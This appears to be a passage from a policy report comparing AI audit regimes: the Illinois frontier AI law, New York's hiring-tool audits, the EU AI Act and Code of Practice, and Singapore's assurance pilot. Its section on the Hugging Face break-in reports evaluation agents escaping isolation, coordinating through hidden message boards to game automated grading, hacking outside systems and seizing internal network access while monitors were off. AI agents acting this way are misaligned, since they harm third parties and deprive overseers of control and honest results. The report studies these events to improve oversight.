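An auditor who checks whether a company kept its own commitments can do little if those commitments are weak. For example, one developer's framework might bar the release of any model above its cyber threshold until two outside firms have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. Another's might say only that leadership will "consider appropriate mitigations". If both release an equally dangerous model after one brief outside test, the first has broken its framework and could face a penalty, while the second can pass its audit by producing minutes of a meeting where leadership considered mitigations.

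The penalty for breaking a framework gives developers a reason to write it vaguely. California's frontier law also covers companies' published commitments, and it has already led to a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". An auditor with access to the company's records could help settle such a dispute, but a developer that has been through one may put fewer checkable promises in its next framework.

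Developers can also lower their standards openly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Illinois would require a developer to publish such a material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The auditor would then presumably judge the developer against the weaker standards.

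Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) suggests strengthening the similar California law by giving companies a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and by letting agencies set safety standards. Another remedy is to widen what auditors check. Under a federal draft from June 2026, they would have checked both compliance with the framework and "the adequacy of the framework and procedures", Cybersecurity Dive reports. An auditor could then have told the second developer that its framework was too vague to protect anyone.

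To judge adequacy, however, an auditor must decide how much risk is acceptable, and experts disagree about that. It is also uncomfortable to leave that decision to a private firm that the developer pays. Illinois's narrower question is easier to answer consistently, but it lets each company set the standards it is audited against. The state could sensibly compromise by setting minimum content, such as thresholds specific enough for two auditors to agree on whether a model had crossed them, and leaving auditors to check compliance.

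### Bias is outside the audit

A hiring tool that rejected every Black applicant in Illinois would not meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, because it would kill nobody, destroy no property and involve none of the three kinds of incident. The auditor also has no duty to examine a developer's policy on discrimination, because that policy is not part of what the Act means by a framework.

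Two other provisions do affect bias audits. Developers must publish each new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and the auditor checks that they have done so. Someone auditing a hiring tool could use this information to check whether the developer of the underlying model allows its use in hiring. This is one of the links between audits that Mökander and colleagues wanted.

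The Act also prevents Illinois cities from regulating frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as state preemption of local AI regulation in general, though the Act mentions only "artificial intelligence frontier models". If Chicago copied New York's law on hiring tools, the copy would probably survive on a plain reading because it would regulate what employers do. A vendor whose tool runs on a frontier model might still challenge it.

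### The argument for auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which appeared six months before Illinois acted, makes the most detailed case for auditing developers. Its lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits, and it has nearly fifty contributors in all. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines part of a system, or a simplified version of it, and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a tester might find that a model refuses every request to hack and conclude that its developer has cyber risk under control, even though the developer could be running a stronger model, without filters, on badly isolated computers.

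Brundage and the other contributors argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and the way the company makes decisions. They want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as errors or the pursuit of a wrong goal
- poor information security, which could let someone steal a model or users' data
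- social effects that emerge from use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

This list is much wider than Illinois's. Illinois covers the first two categories only where the harm could be catastrophic, and it has no equivalent of the fourth. Bias might fit under unintended behaviour, which includes unreliable performance that harms third parties.

The proposal also has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how much confidence to place in an audit.

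| Level | What the auditor does | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and reports mainly on a particular system | The best of current practice, and the suggested minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's word and looks at more of the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes fewer claims for granted and examines the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
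| 4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Illinois does not specify an audit level, but the access it grants and the controls it tells auditors to assess would support an audit at level 2. However, an auditor who mostly read documents the developer selected could also sign a report, and readers would have to judge from the description of methods how thorough the audit was. Requiring each report to state its level would be an easy improvement. With present methods, no auditor could guarantee that the developer had not deceived them.

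Some of the organisations behind the proposal stand to gain from it, since mandatory audits would bring organisations like them more work or influence. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce assess frontier models, UL Solutions tests and certifies products, and the AI Underwriting Company works on insuring AI. Other contributors, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, come from universities, and according to the paper, contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Readers might discount the enthusiasm for the proposal somewhat, but they can test the argument about abstraction errors against events.

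### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents on separate tasks, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions through a shared internal service, where they left each other messages, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

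*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic marking, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked.

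OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **5 July.** After the agents had overloaded the shared service, the security team opened an incident and later rebuilt it. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board, and the evaluations resumed.
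- **8 July.** The agents set up a new board. Three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **19 July.** Another alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to the attack the next day.

OpenAI had also left off many of its usual protections to measure what the models could do, and it was not monitoring their written reasoning during these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that using ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation more than a hundredfold.

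An audit of released models would have missed most of this, because the main model was never going to be released. Testing a model in its ordinary ChatGPT setting could even have reassured auditors. If they had also tested internal models, they might have noticed the cheating that OpenAI later found had increased during training. But they could not have learned from the model alone that the monitors were off.

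An audit of an application would have had nothing to examine, because there was no product, vendor or customer, and Hugging Face was only the victim.

A company-level audit could have covered the main failures. An auditor could have asked which evaluations the monitors watched, who had the authority to stop one, and how a warning from one team reached another. Records and interviews might have exposed these gaps months before July. The auditor would have been much less likely to find the software flaws that the agents used, since nobody knew about some of them and OpenAI had tested the isolation itself. An auditor who visited only in January would have missed the warnings between May and July.

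It is less certain that the audit Illinois requires would have found a violation, because that depends on what OpenAI had promised in its framework. The auditor would have had a clear breach to report if OpenAI had promised to monitor every evaluation of its strongest models. If it had promised to monitor only released models, the auditor could have criticised its controls but might have had to find it compliant.

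The Act requires frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from "internal use", including risk from models that get around oversight, so it goes further than laws that cover only release. But it does not define internal use. A developer could argue that a model still in training or under evaluation is not yet in use, although that is when these agents misbehaved. Illinois could close this gap by defining internal use to include training and evaluation.

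The outside investigation that did take place shows what a legal duty could add. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI without payment and received more than a thousand transcripts, which is unusually generous access. But they agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Mission Local (2026) reports that their scope excluded how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI responded. The investigation hardly examined the company itself. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". In Illinois, a developer could not negotiate its internal controls out of the audit.

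### Laws without an audit, and two proposals

California and New York regulate the same companies but don't require audits. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline, which Illinois also adopted. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of safety practices, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

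A state official told lawmakers that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that the law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and that it did not cover the attack partly because of an exclusion for safety evaluations. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

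Illinois uses very similar definitions, so OpenAI might not have had to report the attack there either. One category in the Illinois Act covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception may not apply. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute at length whether it did. An annual audit gives the state another chance to learn about events that fall short of the reporting threshold.

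Two bills would go beyond Illinois in different ways.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Outside examination of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | None required |
| RAISE Act, New York | Enacted and amended | None required |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Yearly, by an auditor the developer chooses |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | Introduced in July, not passed | Independent audits of the largest developers |
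| ASSURE Act, California | Introduced on 7 December | Evaluators assigned by the state and embedded in the company |

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. It would apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, so it would cover a developer with large investments and little revenue, which Illinois's law might not. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported parts of the bill in September 2026, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as its latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

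The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That could block California's proposal and might weaken the Illinois law. The Illinois law would itself let a developer comply by following a federal law instead, provided the federal law had equivalent rules on incident reporting and outside audits.

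California's ASSURE Act deals most directly with what happened in July. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) explains that developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report incidents like those of the summer, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a favourable reading of the bill's text, reports that the bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

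Because the state would assign the evaluators, developers could not choose lenient ones. Evaluators already inside OpenAI in late May would have had more than six weeks to notice the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face. But evaluators might grow close to the people they work beside, a familiar problem with inspectors who stay at one company for long. OpenAI's own staff noticed the problem and the evaluations still continued, so the bill would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

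## The European Union's separate duties for models and for high-risk uses

New York regulates the use of a hiring tool and Illinois regulates the developer of a frontier model, but neither law makes the developer help the people who audit the tool. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the fullest attempt so far to impose duties at both levels. It covers developers, application makers and deployers, and requires them to pass information along the supply chain. But companies carry out most of the required assessments themselves, and the Act never requires an outside auditor for an ordinary hiring tool.

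The Act applies to companies that put models or AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its term "provider" covers both model developers and tool vendors. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the Act's current text.

### What developers owe

The European Commission, the EU's executive, considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

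Developers have further duties if a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure, and sets no revenue threshold.

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. Teichmann notes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that computation is a practical trigger because developers know how much they have used.

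The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as its test results or number of users.

A developer whose model poses systemic risk must:

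- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering

The Act's preamble allows "internal or independent external testing", so a developer can meet the evaluation duty with its own staff.

### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

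Signatories must assess at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for systemic risk in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search.

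The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can run tests like those on GPT-6 Astra. But it means a shortage of evaluators doesn't have to delay a release. The developer only has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories also give outside researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards, which would help reveal capabilities that refusals can hide. However, the developer chooses the evaluators and makes the final judgement about risk. The outsiders run tests, but nobody asks them for an overall conclusion like the one an Illinois auditor has to sign.

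The Code also covers how the company is run. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment that requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the company's processes for managing it are adequate. An internal audit team can provide this assurance, with outside help "as appropriate". Signatories also review their own safety frameworks at least once a year, considering both whether the framework is good enough and whether they have followed it. Illinois's auditors, who come from outside the company, consider only whether the company has followed its framework.

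The rules are weak on models that never reach the market, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. The Code calls for signatories to manage risk throughout a model's development, but it is uncertain how far either the Act or the Code would have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the vendor of a hiring tool owes

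The Act's strictest rules for applications cover "high-risk" uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. A vendor can claim an exemption if its tool poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs from one file format to another might qualify. A tool that profiles people can never be exempt, and a CV scorer almost certainly profiles people.

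This is much clearer than New York's test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, because it does not depend on how much weight each employer gives the score. A vendor that claims the exemption must also document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the database entry but kept the requirement. Outsiders should therefore be able to tell a vendor that considers itself exempt from one that has ignored the law.

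The vendor of a high-risk tool has three duties that bear directly on bias.

**Risk management.** The vendor must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance. It must continue this for as long as the tool is in use. The vendor in the running example might set a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 for every group at any cut-off its customers can choose, while another vendor might choose 0.6 and write a justification. Unlike New York's law, the Act therefore requires a pass mark, but it lets the vendor choose it.

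**Data.** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the vendor must examine them for bias. A vendor that rents a model can check its own test résumés, but it cannot inspect the text another company used to train the model. For systems that do not involve training a model, the data rules apply only to test data. It is unclear whether a vendor can rely on this exception when its supplier trained the model.

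The tool must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the vendor must state that level in the instructions for use. The Act sets no figure and does not define a correct score for a job applicant. If the vendor measures accuracy by agreement with past recruiters' decisions, and those recruiters were biased, the tool could achieve high accuracy by copying their bias. Later job performance would be a better measure, but employers have no such data for the people they rejected.

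The vendor must also design the tool to keep logs and to let a person oversee it. It must run a quality management system and monitor the tool after sale.

To test for racial bias, the vendor needs to know applicants' race, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act allows vendors to use such data when synthetic or anonymised data is not enough. Since July 2026, it has also allowed employers and model developers to use it under the same conditions. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this would stop an employer from passing such data to its vendor under this provision, so the pooled audits common in New York would be difficult to copy. The law does not treat age and sex as especially sensitive.

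### Where the law requires an outside assessor

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* lists two main procedures. In one, the vendor has the system examined by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. In the other, called internal control, the vendor does the assessment alone.

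Vendors of hiring tools assess their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out three steps. The vendor checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the tool as the documentation describes. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that EU law uses for many products, and registers the tool.

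The table shows who assesses what across the Act and the Code.

| Audit target | Who assesses it | Does the law require an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model without systemic risk | The developer documents it | No |
| Model with systemic risk, under the Act | The developer | No, but the regulator can evaluate the model itself |
| Model with systemic risk, under the Code | The developer and outside evaluators | The Code asks for outsiders, with two exceptions |
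| Hiring tool | The vendor | No |
| Biometric system, such as remote face recognition | The vendor or a notified body | Yes, unless the vendor has fully applied recognised standards |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Depends on the law for that product | Sometimes |
| An employer's use of a hiring tool | The employer monitors it | No |

The Act treats every use on its list of sensitive purposes, apart from biometrics, the same way it treats hiring. These uses include scoring exams and assessing loan applications. Even for regulated products, the Digital Omnibus makes clear that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the manufacturer to bring in a notified body.

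A vendor has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change it did not plan for in the original assessment that affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. This matters when the developer replaces the model inside the tool. The race gap in OpenAI's models changed direction between two generations, so a vendor could hardly assume the old test results still held. It could plan for such updates from the start by choosing a fixed set of test résumés and committing to rerun them after each update.

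### The hiring example under the Act

If the employer with two thousand applicants is a private company in the EU, the Act divides the work among the three companies in the chain as follows.

| Company | Main duties | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model, and manage systemic risk if the model poses it | To the vendor: the model's intended tasks, rules on use, technical requirements, capabilities and limits |
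| Tool vendor | Manage risk, data quality and accuracy; assess and register the tool; monitor it after sale | To the employer: instructions that cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight |
| Employer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep logs, inform workers and applicants | To the vendor: problems it finds and information about performance |

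The developer's documents may be of limited use to the vendor for assessing bias. The Act's minimum list of information for vendors includes the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it, but not the results of any bias tests. The developer has to describe its methods for detecting bias in the training data, but only in the file for regulators.

A bias score for the model would probably not help the vendor much, because such scores don't reliably indicate bias in a finished tool. Advance notice of model updates, continued access to the old version for comparison, and a list of known failures would be more useful. A general duty to explain the model's capabilities and limits might cover some of this. Developers that have signed the Code also agree to answer vendors' requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

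The Digital Omnibus strengthened the vendor's position. The Act already required the vendor of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus amended this provision to expressly name suppliers of AI models, and regulators can now fine companies that breach it. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that extending these duties to developers of general-purpose models was a deliberate part of the negotiations.

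The employer has comparatively few duties. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool, and someone affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in it. It does not have to calculate impact ratios or publish anything about bias. Most private employers are also exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a deployer considers in advance whom a system could harm and how. Public bodies must complete one, as must some private firms, such as banks that score people's credit. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

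The EU gives the main duty to the vendor, rather than to the employer as New York does. The EU's approach should make evidence about the software easier to obtain, but it doesn't require anyone to check the outcomes under each employer's own criteria and cut-off. A vendor can partly make up for this by testing all the settings it offers and warning customers about those that produce large differences between groups.

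### Tracing a bias found late

Suppose the employer notices in spring 2028 that applicants over 50 rarely get an interview. The cause could be the employer's cut-off, the vendor's instructions to the model or a recent update to the model.

The employer can start with its logs, which it must keep for at least six months, a short period for this purpose. An employer with 300 applicants a year would have about 150 on file from six months. If half were over 50, a gap of eight percentage points between the interview rates of older and younger applicants would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The logs also may not record age. If the employer has reason to believe that the tool puts applicants' rights at risk, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the national regulator.

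The vendor can then look up its original test results in the technical documentation, which it has to keep for ten years. To find the cause, it could run résumés that differ only in graduation date through the old and new versions of its own instructions, and then through the old and new versions of the model. If the gap appears only with the new model, the fault probably came from the developer. The vendor still has to fix the tool, disable it or take it off the market. It may also have to report a serious incident to the regulator, usually within 15 days, because the Act counts breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents.

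The vendor can use its written agreement to get help from the developer. If the developer withholds documentation that the Act requires, the vendor can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A national regulator that can't finish its investigation without information about the model can ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the AI Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. National equality bodies can also obtain the vendor's documentation through the regulator. No one involved in New York's audits has comparable powers to get information from companies further up the supply chain.

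An investigation might trace the bias to the model and still find that the developer had broken no rule. The developer must provide information about its model, but it has no general duty to make the model fair for hiring. The Commission counts risks to fundamental rights among systemic risks, so a severe bias that affected applicants across the EU might qualify, but such bias is not one of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess.

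### When a company takes on someone else's duties

The vendor in the example is the provider of the hiring tool from the start. If it modifies the model, it may also become the provider of a new model and take on some of the developer's duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

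Suppose the developer trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵. The vendor fine-tunes the model on two million résumés of 1,000 tokens each, or two billion tokens. This takes 6 × 400 billion × 2 billion operations, which is 4.8 × 10²¹, or about one four-thousandth of the threshold. The vendor would need more than eight billion résumés of that length to cross it.

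If the vendor does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the vendor uses a substitute threshold. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. In the example, the substitute would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a sixth of the true threshold. A developer's secrecy can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers, though this vendor would still be about 700 times below the substitute threshold.

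The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* explains that only exceptional modifications should make a company a provider, and that the company then has to document only the modification. This gives small companies certainty, but the threshold is based on computation, and a change that takes little computation can have large effects. For example, someone who used little computation to remove an open-weight model's refusals would not become the provider of the altered model under the guideline.

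The gap matters less for hiring, where the vendor must test the finished tool however little it changed the model. Teichmann suggests that guidance could instead be based on how much a modification changes the model's behaviour, or whether it prepares the model for a high-risk use. A test based on behaviour would catch more of the changes that matter, but it would be harder to apply because a company might not know whether it had become a provider until it had modified the model and tested it.

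Employers can become providers too, under a different rule. activeMind.legal's *Article 25* sets out the circumstances in which this happens. For the employer in the example, they would be:

- **Putting its own name on the tool.** A staffing agency that sells the vendor's screener under its own brand becomes the provider, although it can agree with the vendor on who does the work.
- **Substantially modifying the tool.** Retraining the scorer on the employer's own past hires could count. Adjusting a cut-off within the range that the vendor planned for probably would not.
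- **Giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.** If the employer pastes résumés into a general chatbot and asks it to rank the candidates, the employer may have created a high-risk hiring system.

The last case is the easiest to fall into by accident. A recruiter who uses a general chatbot to screen applicants could make the employer responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The chatbot's maker would normally have to provide documents, information about known failures and access for testing. But it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore leave the employer with all the duties of a provider and little information about the product. Employers who know about this rule have a good reason to buy a tool designed for screening instead.

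### Dates and enforcement after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for models came into force on schedule, while the EU postponed those for high-risk uses shortly before they were due to begin.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Hiring tools and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
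| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The written agreements between vendors and their suppliers are part of the high-risk rules, so in the hiring example the duty to sign one does not begin until December 2027. Until then, the vendor has to rely on the documentation duty for general-purpose models and on whatever it can negotiate.

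The EU gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Harmonised standards are detailed specifications that the Commission recognises, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. As of that month the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the Code instead, but following the Code doesn't create the same presumption.

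The delay also creates an incentive to launch early. The high-risk rules will not apply to a hiring tool that was on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore release a screener in November 2027 and keep selling the same version without a conformity assessment. This exemption may not last for tools built on rented models, because developers retire old models and switching to a new one could count as a significant change, a question the Act does not settle.

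Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the model duties. It can evaluate models itself or hire independent experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about this year's safety incidents, including how they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

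National authorities will supervise most hiring tools. The Digital Omnibus makes an exception where the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the tool. The AI Office then supervises the provider and can enter its premises, copy its records, demand access to its systems and appoint outside auditors. For example, if OpenAI sold its own résumé screener in Europe, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise an independent vendor's screener built on the same model. The detailed procedure for the AI Office's cases was still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute called for better protection of outsiders who supply information in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

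Companies are also waiting for guidance on how to divide their duties. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on value-chain responsibilities in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In May it issued draft guidelines, with practical examples, on which systems count as high-risk, according to *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The draft helps vendors work out whether the rules apply to their tools, but it doesn't settle what developers must give them.

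### Vendors that cannot see inside the model

Critics often object that the Act makes vendors answer for models they did not build and cannot inspect. Teichmann describes how a vendor bases its risk assessment on what the developer chooses to document, then bases its instructions to the employer on that assessment. An omission by the developer can therefore reach the employer even if no one further down the chain was careless.

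The criticism is only partly right about bias, because a vendor can measure gaps between groups without seeing inside the model. But the vendor needs the developer's help to explain or correct those gaps, so the amended duty to agree on information and access is reasonable in principle. However, the law leaves the details to negotiation, and a small vendor is in a weak position against a developer with thousands of other customers. Standard terms approved by the Commission would probably help such vendors more than the threat of a fine, which a developer could avoid by signing a vague agreement.

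The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the need for a written agreement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, this rule requires a developer that publishes a model's weights to have an agreement with every vendor that builds a hiring tool on them, including vendors it has never heard of. A licence might serve as the agreement, but it could not easily provide the technical help the Act calls for. A vendor with the weights can, however, do some of the investigation itself.

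Other critics think the Act asks too much of companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to excessive demands on high-risk systems and considers the Digital Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real. That second claim is fair for the vendor's main duties, which return almost intact in December 2027. But it understates the changes to what companies owe each other, since model suppliers now face fines if they fail to meet their duties to the vendors that depend on them.

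### Whether companies can assess themselves

Critics who want stricter enforcement object to self-assessment. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computation and test results. The letter concerns frontier models, where the AI Office can at least run its own evaluations. The argument is stronger for hiring tools, which may never have an outside examination unless someone complains or a regulator decides to investigate.

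In defence of the EU's approach, a self-assessment under the Act covers much more than New York's outside audit. The vendor has to consider age and disability as well as race and sex, test whether the tool works, and keep records that a regulator can demand years later. Requiring a notified body to assess every hiring tool would also be difficult now, because the standards are unfinished and there may not be enough qualified assessors.

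But the vendor chooses its own thresholds, judges its own results and loses sales if the tool fails, and it doesn't have to publish its bias tests. The public database will contain the instructions for use, which should state the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Applicants may learn something from these instructions, but nobody independent will have checked them. The EU could partly address this without auditing every tool by having regulators repeat the vendors' bias tests on a random sample of registered hiring tools each year.

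## Singapore's tests of applications built on general-purpose models

To repeat vendors' bias tests, European regulators would need people who know how to test a finished product that runs on someone else's model. In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn what such testing involves. The voluntary pilot paired companies that had built or deployed generative AI products with specialist testing firms.

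### How the pilot worked

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 deployers, including some vendors, and 16 testers from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. The deployers came from ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Almost all their products were already live, some only for a limited group of users. Twelve products served a company's own staff, and twelve kept a person involved in each decision or answer.

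The tester had to come from outside the company that built or ran the product and test the whole application. The pilot did not cover whether companies had followed proper procedures, which is most of what an auditor in Illinois will check. IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how people test applications, so they did not ask to see the results.

Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. The most common concerns were inaccurate output, breaches of industry or company rules, and harmful content. Unfair bias was a less common concern. Some risks were specific to the application. The makers of a scam-checking service worried that attackers could trick it into labelling a fraudulent message as genuine, and a company with a chatbot for Malaysian public services worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities.

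Testers rarely relied on standard benchmarks except for general risks such as harmful content. They used historical records, wrote questions about the deployer's documents, simulated unusual customers and attacked the products. Most used both human reviewers and AI judges, which are language models, to grade the answers.

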